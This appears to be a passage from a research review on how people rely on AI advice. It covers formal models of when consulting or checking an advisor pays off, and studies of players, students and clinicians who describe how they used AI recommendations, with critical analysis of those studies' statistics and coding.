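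Consulting the advisor when she is sure as well would not make her decisions more accurate. When she is sure, the odds that she is right are 9 to 1. If the advisor disagrees, those odds are divided by 3, which still leaves 3 to 1 in her favour. When she is unsure, her odds are only about 1.2 to 1, so if the two disagree, the advisor is more likely to be right. These calculations assume that the two err independently and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. In this example, someone who combined all the evidence perfectly would make the same decisions as someone who consulted the advisor only when unsure.

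The gain over working alone is the share of unsure cases multiplied by the difference between the advisor's accuracy and the person's on those cases, here 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points. This gain disappears if her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy. She would then be right on 76% of the cases she felt sure about and 76% of the rest, and following the advisor on the rest would give 75.6% overall, slightly worse than working alone.

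The gain also disappears if the advisor does poorly on the cases she is unsure of. An advisor that is right on 88.3% of her sure cases and 55% of her unsure ones has an overall accuracy of 75%, but using it leaves her at 76%. An advisor that is right on 60% of her sure cases and 70% of her unsure ones has an overall accuracy of only 64%, but using it raises her to 82%. An advisor's overall accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show how much it will help someone who uses it this way.

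The calculation also assumes that she follows the advisor whenever she is unsure. If she switched in a random half of the disagreements, her total would be 80%. Matching her switch rate to how often the advisor is right would also lose accuracy. When she is unsure and the two disagree, the advisor is right about 71% of the time, so she would be right on about 71% of these disagreements if she always switched, but on only about 59% if she switched in a random 71% of them. The best switch rate is either 0% or 100% unless the person has some way to tell in which disagreements the advisor is right.

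### Workload and the cost of errors

Accuracy is only part of what matters when choosing a strategy. Lehner and Yeo's formal model of how clinicians might use an AI to read scans also accounts for the consequences of different errors. In their main example, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. The clinician finds 145 of the cancers alone and 160 with the AI. The AI helps her find 25 cancers she would have missed but leads her to miss 10 she would have found. It also increases the number of healthy patients she correctly clears from 620 to 640.

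Lehner and Yeo assign 2 points to a cancer found, −10 to a cancer missed, −1 to a false alarm and 1 to a correct all-clear. The average value per patient rises from 0.18 without the AI to 0.40 with it. They then add a penalty of 30 points for each cancer that the clinician misses with the AI but would have found alone, because reviewers could blame her for deferring to the AI and a lawsuit could follow. They assume that reviewers discover 80% of these cases but only 1% of the cancers found thanks to the AI. After these and some smaller adjustments, the value to the clinic falls to about 0.15, less than without the AI, even though patients are better off.

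The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. Cutting the penalty from 30 to 26 would make using the AI worthwhile for the clinic. Comparing patterns of use is more informative, and Lehner and Yeo simulate several.

| Pattern of use | Effect on patients | Effect on the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept the AI's reading | Better | Worse |
| Accept it when the AI is confident, otherwise work alone | Better | Worse, especially if the AI and clinician often differ |
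| The same, but never accept "no cancer" automatically | Better | Better |
| Accept a confident "cancer", otherwise weigh the AI's reading and explanation | Better still | Lower than in the row above, and possibly worse than without the AI |
| Read alone first and consult the AI when unsure | Better | Better |

Never automatically accepting "no cancer" helps the clinic because it almost eliminates the errors with the largest penalty. The clinician in effect follows the AI when it answers "cancer" and ignores it when it answers "no cancer", which is sensible when one kind of error has a much larger penalty than the other. The success of consulting the AI only when unsure is harder to interpret, because Lehner and Yeo also halved the penalty in that simulation, arguing that a clinician who used the AI as a second opinion would be less open to blame.

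Consulting only when unsure also takes more work, since the clinician reads every scan herself. The model has a setting for workload, but none of the published results use it. In the earlier yes-or-no example, if each case takes five minutes, judging 100 cases takes 500 minutes and gives 84 right answers. Following the advisor gives 75 with almost no effort, so each extra right answer takes about 56 minutes. The extra time could easily be worthwhile for cancer scans but not for sorting holiday photographs.

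Checking the advice is another way to spend the effort. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, compares solving a task alone, accepting the AI's answer unchecked and verifying it, with a cost for each. Leaving out partly correct answers, verifying beats accepting when

$$P(\text{AI wrong}) \times P(\text{person detects it}) \times P(\text{person then answers correctly}) > \text{cost of checking}$$

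where the cost is in units of one right answer. Suppose the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and the person detects 60% of its errors and corrects 76% of those. Checking then adds 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, so it's worth doing at a cost of 5 points. If she detects only 20% of the errors, it adds 3.8 points and she should accept the answers unchecked. In Biswas's model, harder tasks make checking more expensive and errors harder to detect, so people may reasonably check less on tasks where the AI is wrong more often.

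*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds that the worker and the institution can have different interests. In its model, the worker chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, while the institution benefits from successful work and bears some of the cost of the effort. A worker who finds checking tedious might therefore follow the AI when her employer would prefer her to check.

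Ignoring the advice is reasonable when it can't improve a person's answers on the cases she finds hard, either because the model is much less accurate there or because it repeats her mistakes. It can also be reasonable when she is nearly as accurate as the model and reading its output takes longer than answering alone. Saving effort can justify following a model that is slightly less accurate than she is. Suppose she is right 76% of the time and the model 75%. Subtracting 5 points for the effort of answering alone and 1 point for accepting the advice leaves 71 for answering alone and 74 for following the model.

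The case for routinely following advice is stronger when people can't tell good advice from bad. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their decisions were therefore right in at most 63.9% of trials, so they would have done better to accept all the advice. They had some ability to spot errors, since they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But overriding a yes-or-no answer improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden advice is wrong, and here about a third was. More detailed interfaces changed how often participants accepted the advice but didn't make them better at telling when it was wrong.

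A person who follows an AI's advice for good reasons will still accept some wrong answers, and the usual definition of appropriate reliance counts each of these as over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) criticises that definition because it depends on how each case turns out. It proposes judging the strategy instead, so that deferring is appropriate when the AI's expected performance is better than the person's. Biswas gives an example in which an AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers unchecked is the best available choice. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, a person who does this still has an over-reliance score of 0.15.

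## What people write when asked how they used the advice

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, grouped written answers from the 58 players they recruited from Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers contribute to Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

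Inkpen and colleagues had players judge 40 videos alone and later another 40 with a simulated assistant, whose recommendation was on the screen from the start. Before each test, players practised on other videos and learned the right answers. The assistant came in three versions, each of which was right on 75% of the videos overall but made different errors. The balanced version was right on 75% of both stalled and flowing videos. The stall-leaning version was right on 95% of stalled videos and 55% of flowing ones, and the flow-leaning version was right on 55% of stalled videos and 95% of flowing ones. Players' average accuracy rose from 66% alone to 73% with the assistant. The researchers then asked players how they had used its recommendations, "if at all".

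In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) studied a larger group of 600 online participants, who labelled photographs and could then describe in writing how they had chosen the labels. Each participant labelled 16 photographs, 12 of them digitally altered with blur, snow or frost. They chose from 1,000 possible labels and earned 25 cents for each right answer. A quarter of them worked without a model. The other 450 saw either the model's single best suggestion, its ten best suggestions, or a prediction set, which is a list that gets longer when the model is less certain, so that it should contain the right label about 95% of the time. Participants chose the right label 41% of the time without the model and 63% to 66% of the time with it.

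| What people wrote | Blood vessels | Photographs, one suggestion | Photographs, ten suggestions | Photographs, prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the advice only when unsure or when the image was hard | 33% (19 people) | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| Judged first, then compared with the advice | 17% (10) | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Looked at the advice first, then checked it | no such group | 17% | 32% | 39% |
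| Acted mainly on advice of "stalled" | 9% (5) | no such group | no such group | no such group |
| Ignored the advice | 10% (6) | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The percentages for the blood vessel task assume that all 58 players answered the question, as Inkpen and colleagues write. But only 47 people completed the ratings in the same survey, and the answers to another question add up to 52. If 47 people answered this one, 40% rather than 33% would have said they used the assistant when unsure, and 7 answers rather than 18 would fall outside the named groups.

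### Consulting the advice only when unsure

The most common strategy among the Stall Catchers players was to use the assistant when unsure. To see whether it helped, Inkpen and colleagues grouped players by their accuracy without the assistant: 16 low performers averaged 51%, 33 middle performers 68% and 9 high performers 88%. They report results for the 11 middle performers who described this strategy. Four of the five with the balanced assistant did worse than they had alone. Both players with the flow-leaning version improved, as did all four with the stall-leaning version, who also became more accurate than the assistant.

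Players working alone recognised 75% of flowing videos but only 57% of stalled ones, so the stall-leaning version was strongest on the videos they found harder. Seven of the eight middle performers who had this version improved, whatever they wrote about their strategy. The results are therefore weaker support than they appear for the idea that consulting an advisor when unsure works best if the advisor is good at the cases a person finds hard.

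The results for the balanced version are harder to explain. It recognised far more stalls than the players did, so consulting it on difficult videos should have helped. Only one of the seven other middle performers who used it did worse than they had alone. Perhaps the players who consulted it when unsure were often confident when they were wrong. Chance could also explain the results. Each test had 40 videos, so a player whose true accuracy stays at 68% will often score 10 percentage points higher or lower the second time.

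The players also seem to have known little about where the assistant was weak. Of the 52 who answered a question about its errors, 33 thought it made as many on flowing videos as on stalled ones, the most common answer for all three versions of the assistant. People who consult an advisor when unsure can decide when to look by knowing only their own weak spots, but they need to know the advisor's to decide whether to accept its recommendation.

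Players differed greatly in how well they made that second decision. Low and high performers agreed with the assistant about equally often, on 74% and 73% of videos, but low performers accepted about 64% of its wrong recommendations and high performers only 20%. Two players could truthfully give the same account of when they used the advice and still differ this much in how well they used it.

In the photograph task, 25% of people given ten suggestions consulted the model only on hard images, compared with 8% of those given one suggestion and 10% of those given a prediction set. With 150 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A single suggestion takes only a glance to read, so people have little reason to save it for hard images. But reading effort can't be the whole explanation, because a long prediction set takes more effort to read than ten suggestions, and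 few people saved that for hard images either.

Turning to the model only when a photograph was too blurred to recognise was risky in this task, because the model would often have given bad advice on difficult images. Among the distorted photographs that Zhang and colleagues classed as hard, the model's top suggestion was right for only 1 in 20. For one half of these photographs, people who saw that suggestion were right 17% of the time, compared with 24% for people without a model. For the other half, the figures were 41% and 52%. The researchers used the model's errors to decide which photographs were hard, so these may not be exactly the ones that people struggled with.

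### Checking one's own answer against the advice

Ten Stall Catchers players wrote that they used the assistant to verify their own decision or rewatched the video if the assistant disagreed with them. Five others said they acted mainly when it recommended "stalled". One of these five wrote that rewatching the video "helped me catch a stall I missed".

Players in both groups said the advice prompted them to look at the evidence again. Together the groups have 15 players, close to the 19 who used the assistant when unsure, so that strategy's lead looks larger partly because these groups are counted separately. The smaller group probably exists because the game asks players to find stalls. Nobody wrote about going back to check a recommendation of "flowing".

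In the photograph task, 20% to 23% of people said they formed their own idea first and then looked for a match among the predictions, whichever display they saw. That answer describes only the order in which they did things. Someone whose idea matched no prediction could have kept it, switched to a suggestion or studied the photograph again.

In both tasks the advice was visible from the start, so people who judged first must have chosen to disregard it until they had made up their minds. As in other advice-first studies, their final choices cannot confirm this. The written answers are useful because they describe the order of events, which the recorded choices don't show, but this also makes the answers hard for researchers to check.

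### Starting from the advice and following it

Some people looked at the predictions first and then checked them against their own knowledge, which is close to anchoring. This strategy became more common as the display offered more labels, rising from 17% with one suggestion to 32% with ten and 39% with a prediction set, probably because a list saved people from searching through 1,000 labels. With a single suggestion, 60% of people used the map of related labels to find a better match, compared with 23% and 28% in the other two groups. The Stall Catchers players had only two possible answers and nothing to search for, which may be why no similar group emerged from what they wrote.

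Neither set of researchers counted simply following the advice as a separate strategy. Inkpen and colleagues mention players who followed the assistant blindly, including one who did so "out of laziness", but these answers must be among those they labelled "other". Zhang and colleagues counted people who said they trusted the predictions: 23 who were shown one suggestion, 35 shown ten and 26 shown a prediction set. Trust is an attitude, so these numbers don't show how many people copied the predictions. Some of these people did describe a rule based on the model's confidence rather than their own, which was to trust suggestions with a high confidence score or those at the top of the list.

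Zhang and colleagues also give figures for people who "fully relied" on the predictions.

| Share who "fully relied" on the predictions | One suggestion | Ten suggestions | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 39% | 95% | 90% |
| Distorted photographs | 3% | 25% | 48% |

These figures come from recorded choices rather than participants' own accounts, because Zhang and colleagues define full reliance as submitting only labels that appeared among the predictions. However, the paper presents the figures alongside the written strategies and describes some of them as what participants "reported".

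These figures have the same weakness as an agreement rate when used to measure reliance. For ordinary photographs, the ten suggestions almost always included the right label, so a person who recognised every object without help would usually count as fully reliant. Comparing ordinary and distorted photographs is also misleading, because each person labelled 4 ordinary ones and 12 distorted ones. If someone has a 90% chance of picking a displayed label on each photograph, independently of the others, they have a 66% chance of doing so on all 4 but only a 28% chance on all 12. Full reliance would therefore look much rarer on the distorted photographs even if people used the predictions equally often on both.

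### Ignoring the advice and refusing to use it

In the photograph task, between 1% and 3% of people wrote that they relied only on their own judgement. Six Stall Catchers players, all middle performers, said they ignored the assistant, and four of them became less accurate in the second test. Inkpen and colleagues take this as a sign that ignoring the assistant often hurt performance.

This conclusion is doubtful. People who ignore advice miss any improvement it could have brought, but they have no reason to do worse than they did alone. Two of the players fell from 60% to 55% and from 75% to 70%, a difference of two videos out of 40. If each player's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least four out of six would fall about a third of the time. It's also unclear whether all six ignored the assistant. One wrote that they looked at the recommendation only after deciding for themselves,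 so they could equally have been counted among the players who used it as a check.

A person might ignore an assistant because they think they are better at the task. After the practice round with the assistant, in which players learned the right answers, they rated their own performance at 3.19 out of 5 and the assistant's at 2.45. After the test, in which they didn't learn the answers, the ratings were 3.06 and 3.32, and the difference was no longer significant. The assistant was equally accurate in both rounds, so the low rating after practice probably came from seeing its mistakes.

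Of the 30 players who improved with the assistant and gave ratings, 16 rated it above themselves and 3 rated it below. Of the 11 who got worse, only 1 rated it above themselves and 5 rated it below. Inkpen and colleagues suggest that players who thought more highly of the assistant trusted it more and so gained more from it. But skill could explain much of this pattern, since 15 of the 16 low performers improved, and they had good reason to rate the assistant above themselves. The researchers did not match the ratings with the written strategies, so it is unclear whether the players who ignored the assistant thought they were better than it.

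Some people refuse to use AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university about their use, for academic writing, of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Help with an essay differs from a recommendation about a single decision, but the survey is useful because it combined a rating scale with open questions.

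The scale had 20 statements, which students rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Hossain averaged the ratings for each of four types of reliance and assigned every student to the type with the highest average.

| Type | What it means | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Using AI deliberately and checking what it produces | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | Using it for limited tasks, such as rephrasing sentences | 30.9% |
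| Dialogic | Developing text with it over several rounds | 30.4% |
| Dependent | Handing over the writing and revising little | 4.5% |

Of the 361 students who answered one of the open questions, 47 (13%) said they refused to use AI on principle, and 45 mentioned its effect on the environment. But the scale had no type for people who don't use AI. Students who disagreed with nearly every statement usually still averaged highest on the Strategic ones. This is probably because several of those are about checking AI text, which a sceptic can endorse more easily than statements about writing with it. The scale therefore grouped students who refused to use AI with those who used it sparingly and carefully.

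Hossain writes that a student's highest average had to reach at least 5 to count, and that all 382 students met this requirement. But Hossain also writes that the principled non-users had scores close to the bottom of the scale. These statements can't both be true of the same scores, so either the requirement did not work as described or the non-users scored higher than Hossain suggests.

The four types themselves are uncertain too. Hossain analysed which statements students tended to rate alike and found four groups, but they did not match the four types. The Instrumental and Dialogic statements formed a single group, while the Strategic ones split into deliberate use and critical checking.

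The questions about writing outcomes had a similar problem with non-use, because they all asked students whether they used AI tools to achieve something, such as better quality. Strategic students averaged 2.37 out of 7 on quality and Dependent students 5.24. Hossain points out that a student who writes well without AI has to give a low rating, so the lower average doesn't mean that Strategic students wrote worse essays.

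Open questions can uncover a group that a rating scale would miss, but fewer people answer them. In Hossain's pilot with 143 students, the completion rate was 38% for open questions and 87% for rating items, so the main survey had three open questions instead of six. The 13% includes only students who mentioned their refusal without being asked about it, so the true share could be higher.

### Reasons people give for rejecting advice

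People may also reject advice because they find it hard to carry out. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri analysed written answers from 247 people who had played a kitchen-management game in an earlier experiment. Players assigned chopping, cooking and plating to virtual workers and tried to complete four burger orders as quickly as possible. After the chef, the fastest worker, left the kitchen, an algorithm that had learned from previous games recommended that the server cook twice.

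This advice seemed bad because the server took 12 time steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef took 8. But it kept the work moving, and players could achieve the fastest possible time, 34 steps, only by following it. In the last round, 19% of players who received the tip achieved that time, compared with fewer than 1% of those who received a different tip or none. Yet only 24% to 48% of players given the tip followed it, depending on the round. Of those given a more intuitive tip from human players, that the server should cook once, 83% to 88% followed it.

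Lee and Sinchaisri found three common reasons for not using the algorithm's tip. Players thought it made no sense, could not work out how to fit it into their plan, or had tried it and got a worse result. Less often, they wrote that they didn't understand the tip, had lost count of how often the server had cooked, or worried that experimenting would reduce their pay.

Only some of these reasons involve distrust. A player who can't fit the tip into a plan may believe it is right and still not follow it. A player can also follow the tip without benefiting. One person had the server cook twice in three of the four rounds and needed at least 40 steps each time. From the recorded moves alone, the first player would appear to reject the algorithm and the second to trust it, but both impressions could be wrong.

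The written answers also showed that players understood the tip in different ways. Some treated it as a rule they had to obey, others as a general hint to use the server more. Some tried it as an experiment. Others ignored it at first, but for some of them it drew attention to an option they tried later, when their own plans had failed. By the definition used here, these players did not ignore the advice throughout the game, because it eventually affected what they did.

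Lee and Sinchaisri print each quotation next to the player's recorded moves, and most of the quotations match the moves. For example, one player wrote that they tried the tip once and then ignored it, and they had the server cook twice in the first round and once in each later round. But another player, who found the tip "kind of suspicious at first", followed it in all four rounds. The researchers grouped this player with those who initially ignored the tip, treating a stated doubt as a description of behaviour. Because the researchers chose the quotations to illustrate themes, we can't tell from them how often such mismatches occur.

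### How wording and coding affect the results

Lee and Sinchaisri later had 60 new players try the same game and rate the reasons that the earlier players had written down. Only one of the 247 earlier players had mentioned worrying about pay, but when the researchers listed it as a possible reason, 57% of the new players agreed that it had kept them from using the tip. One earlier player had mentioned losing count, and 38% of the new players agreed with that reason.

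People may leave a real reason out of a written answer because it doesn't occur to them or seems too minor to mention. They may also agree with a reason on a list because it sounds plausible. Here the written answers may have been the better guide to what mattered, because the three reasons players wrote down most often were also the ones linked to a lower intention to follow the tip in later rounds. Worry about pay had no consistent link to that intention. With only 60 players and many comparisons, this evidence is only suggestive.

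Rating scales also let people agree with several descriptions at once. Of the new players, 70% agreed that they first saw the tip as a helpful hint, and 45% agreed that they saw it as probably flawed but worth trying, so at least 15% agreed with both. Sorting written answers into separate groups can make people's views look more distinct than they are.

The wording of the question affects which strategies people mention. Inkpen and colleagues asked directly how players had used the recommendations, and the words "if at all" made it easy to admit ignoring them. Zhang and colleagues asked how people had found the right label, with or without the predictions, so many answers were about the search tools or about comparing photographs. Someone who wrote only about searching may also have consulted the model on hard images, which may partly explain why that strategy was less common in the photograph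 task. Lee and Sinchaisri asked players what they thought of the tip and how they "incorporate[d]" it, which invites opinions and implies that they used it.

Coding the answers adds further uncertainty, especially for small groups. Two researchers coded the Stall Catchers answers and agreed 85% of the time. If this refers to the final groups, it is far above the roughly 25% expected by chance. But disagreement on 15% of 58 answers would affect about nine people, more than the whole group who ignored the assistant. In the photograph study, two researchers each coded half the answers and discussed the ambiguous ones, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed independently.

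In both image tasks, some people wrote that they used the advice when unsure, some that they compared it with their own answer, and some that they ignored it, even though the questions and displays differed. The exact share of people giving each answer is much less reliable. Whether people describe starting from the advice depends more on the display, and acting mainly on "stalled" recommendations makes sense only in a task where people look for stalls.

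A single answer at the end also hides changes in strategy. One Stall Catchers player stopped paying attention to the assistant after several videos, and some kitchen players rejected the tip for two rounds before trying it. Students told Hossain that over several semesters they had moved from depending on AI to using it more selectively. Having people think aloud as they decide would show when their strategy changes.

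## What professionals say while they decide and in interviews

When people think aloud, each remark belongs to a particular decision, so a transcript can show changes of strategy that a later summary would miss. But speaking may also change how people decide. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which voicing thoughts did not affect performance, but instructions to explain them improved it. Researchers therefore try to get people to say what they are thinking without explaining it. This is hard when a model's advice differs from a doctor's judgment, because she will naturally talk about why she disagrees. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of physicians making diagnoses, says that people may give more acceptable answers when a researcher is listening, and that they cannot report steps they take automatically. Those steps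 probably include the unintended influence of advice that Schultze and colleagues found.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud about four patients from real hospital records who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the intravenous fluids and the vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They decided on the first patient without advice and on the next three with advice from a version of the AI Clinician. This model sorts patients into 750 states and recommends the doses it estimates will save the most lives in each. The researchers picked moments when its advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

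They then coded the transcripts and sorted the clinicians into four groups.

| Group | How they used the advice | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Advice had no influence | Accepted all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Kept to their own assessment | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate | Accepted some parts and rejected or delayed others | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider | Accepted all of it or none of it | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
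| Trust | Accepted at least part of it every time | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The Ignore group matches the strategy of ignoring. The Consider group consulted the model only when unsure and then followed it. For example, one member was ambivalent about a patient and followed the AI's recommendation, but confidently dismissed its advice on another patient. The Trust group comes closest to the strategy of following, although its two members accepted the whole recommendation in only half of their decisions.

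Negotiating doesn't fit any of the five strategies unless each part of the advice counts as a separate decision. Some clinicians accepted the fluids but not the vasopressors, or the other way round. Some agreed with the treatment but changed the dose. Another was glad to take the AI's dose once they agreed with the treatment, because that left one less decision to make. Others changed the timing, including one who said they would give fluids first and start the recommended vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A record made at that moment would show a rejection, even though the clinician might follow the advice later the same day.

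Sorting the clinicians into groups makes the advice look more influential than it was. Seventeen of the 24 were in groups that used it, but it had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions. The groups are also unreliable because each clinician made only three decisions. If the advice influences a clinician half the time, there is a one in eight chance that none of her three decisions will show any influence, which would put her in the Ignore group.

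The clinicians' choices matched the AI's recommendation about 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and practice could have contributed to it, because the patient they assessed without the AI always came first. Most of the matches were probably not due to the advice. For two of the four patients, the AI recommended what most of the senior physicians had chosen without it. About 24 of the roughly 30 decisions that matched the AI's advice also matched this majority choice, and the transcripts show a clinician fully accepting the advice in only 12.

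Clinicians agreed with the senior physicians' majority choice in 63% of decisions without advice and 50% with it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the AI may have moved clinicians away from the typical treatment without moving them all the way to the one it recommended, which is what negotiation would produce. But they defined the majority choice using the unaided decisions, so those decisions were bound to agree with it more often, which explains at least some of the 13-point difference.

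### Doubt that leaves the decision unchanged

Some clinicians kept their treatment but became less sure of it. One still gave fluids, but said that the AI had made them think more about starting vasopressors and that without it they would not have hesitated. For others, the advice confirmed their decision and made them feel better about it, though this was less common than doubt.

These clinicians resemble the radiologist described earlier, who becomes less confident but keeps her answer. Sivaraman and colleagues describe such doubt as part of ignoring the advice, but three of the four clinicians they cite for it appear elsewhere in the paper as examples of negotiation. So the same person may doubt but keep her decision for one patient and change it for another.

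The ratings only partly support these remarks. Clinicians rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the AI's most detailed display than when they had no AI. Their confidence in their own treatment choices did not differ significantly between displays and, if anything, rose with more explanation. The average could hide doubt among some clinicians if others felt reassured.

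Clinicians' reasons for overruling the AI were mostly about information it lacked. Eleven mentioned bedside checks, such as raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluids would help. Such checks are a good reason to overrule a model at a real bedside, but in the study the clinicians could not do them and had roughly the same data as the AI. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the usual guideline of giving fluids before vasopressors, and some of them dismissed its advice when it did not.

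### Whether the clinicians were right to accept or reject the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues could not say which clinicians used the advice well, because nobody knew the best treatment for these patients. The records contain each patient's outcome under the treatment they received, but not what would have happened under another. Estimates of the AI Clinician's quality come from similar records, so they have the same gap. The seven clinicians who ignored it may have been right that its advice was poor, or they may have missed a chance to treat their patients better.

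The researchers still call negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw several reasonable treatments and had specific reasons for overriding parts of the advice. They base this on the clinicians' reasoning rather than on results. Accepting only part of the advice could even do harm, since the model scores fluids and vasopressors as a combination. A clinician who takes only the vasopressor dose may end up with a combination that the model would score badly.

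*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which 228 physicians treated six difficult cases with a newer model. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for these cases, which provided a standard for judging the physicians' decisions. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal one 31.8% of the time.

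This seems to be partly because the physicians changed poor recommendations slightly. The researchers placed the treatments on a grid of fluids and vasopressors and counted how often physicians chose a treatment next to the one the AI recommended. Seeing the advice reduced these choices from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good, but they rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. These physicians were anchoring, as this report uses the term, and tended to make larger corrections when the advice was worse.

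This is better evidence for partial acceptance than the 2023 study could provide, but the gap between 56.3% and 31.8% exaggerates the benefit. Physicians without any advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the improvement over that rate was not significant. Physicians also became more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, and this increase was not clearly larger when the advice was good. With only six cases, the results depend heavily on whether the best treatment happened to lie next to the poor recommendation.

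The physicians' own comments gave little indication of this pattern. Of the 158 who wrote comments, seven said the advice had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), another think-aloud study, describes how advice influenced physicians without asking whether they accepted it. The 25 physicians worked through sepsis cases with displays that combined several kinds of information, such as unusual features of the patient or what other clinicians had done. The researchers coded how each item affected the physician's reasoning, for example by helping to resolve a contradiction or bringing up an alternative treatment. Most of these effects would count as checking again.

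### Monitoring oneself and monitoring the system

Researchers can check whether a diagnosis is right, which makes it easier to see whether the reasoning behind it led to the right answer. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues studied 68 novice physicians, many of them still medical students, and 12 experienced radiologists. Each thought aloud while deciding whether three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). For the first patient, they saw a lung scan. For the other two, they also saw a table of lung measurements and an AI's verdict of "COPD" or "NO COPD", which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The scan and the table always pointed to the right diagnosis.

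In the main experiment, with 47 novices, 77% were right without the AI, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first reached the right diagnosis but only 24 were right in the end, so at least 12 must have given up a right diagnosis. Correct advice helped fewer people, because only eight of 42 had started with the wrong diagnosis, and at least four of those eight changed to the right one.

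These physicians had some excuse for following wrong advice, because the researchers had told them that the AI was right 90% of the time. Someone who believes this and is right 77% of the time alone has good reason to defer. Jussupow and colleagues calculate that if the advice had been right 90% of the time, physicians responding in the same way would have been right about 87% of the time, which is better than working alone but slightly worse than always following the AI. But the physicians also had data in front of them that contradicted the wrong advice, so a careful check could have caught it.

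The researchers identified five patterns in the transcripts, and three of the patterns have two versions. They explain the patterns by what people monitored. A physician can assess how sound her own reasoning is (self-monitoring) or how sound the AI's is (system-monitoring).

| Pattern | What the physician does | Final diagnosis is right when | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation, based on data | Reads the data, then finds that the AI agrees | Her own reading is right | Cannot be told, since they agree |
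| Confirmation, based on the AI | Builds her first view on the advice | The AI is right | Following |
| Belief conformity, ignoring the AI | Trusts her own ability more and looks no further | Her first view is right | Ignoring |
| Belief conformity, favouring the AI | Trusts the AI's ability more and looks no further | The AI is right | Following |
| Self-justification | Goes back over her own reasoning only | Her first view is right | Checking again, then usually ignoring |
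| System-justification, supporting the AI | Looks for data that fit the advice | The AI is right | Checking again, then following |
| System-justification, explaining away | Looks for a reason why the AI went wrong | Her first view is right | Checking again, then ignoring |
| Active consideration | Examines both her own reasoning and the AI's | Usually, whether or not the AI is right | Checking again |

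When the AI disagrees with a physician, she first compares her general confidence in herself with her general confidence in the system. If one is much stronger, she decides at once. Otherwise she goes back to the data. Physicians who only retrace their own reasoning tend to miss evidence that the AI is right, while those who think only about the AI tend to find either support for its conclusion or an excuse to reject it.

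One novice saw signs of COPD, but the AI's result was negative, so he diagnosed emphysema, a kind of lung damage that is often a symptom of COPD. This let him agree with the AI while still recording that the patient was unwell. His partial acceptance of the advice, in a task that seemed to allow only "yes" or "no", led to the wrong diagnosis. Another novice rejected wrong advice because she thought a single lung-density value had caused the AI's error. She was right to reject the advice, but the value was fine, and the same reasoning could have led her to reject correct advice.

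A novice who practised active consideration deliberately made her own diagnosis before taking the AI's into account. When she noticed that the two differed, she went through the scan again from top to bottom, looking for anything that might support the AI's diagnosis, and then kept her own.

Jussupow and colleagues conclude that only active consideration deals successfully with both correct and incorrect advice. This follows partly from how they define the patterns, because a person who keeps her first view will be right when that view was right, whatever she monitors. Their empirical finding is that physicians who examined both sides usually reached the right diagnosis. It rests on few cases, especially among students without clinical experience, who rarely examined both sides. Examining both sides was also unusually useful because the data were clear. On an ambiguous scan, it might have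 left a physician as unsure as before.

Physicians' confidence did not reliably indicate how they had reached a decision. Those who explained the AI's advice away gave an average confidence rating of 3.34, although the faults they found in the AI's data did not exist. Those who actively considered the advice gave nearly the same rating, 3.30. Those who favoured the AI were the least confident, at 1.81, and half of them said they would have liked to ask a human expert.

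The order of the information also mattered. When the advice appeared only after the scan and the table, as it did for 21 of the novices and eight of the radiologists, people ignored the AI much more often and fewer based their first view on its advice. This fits the earlier finding that people who answer first have less opportunity to anchor on a model. However, the novices' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

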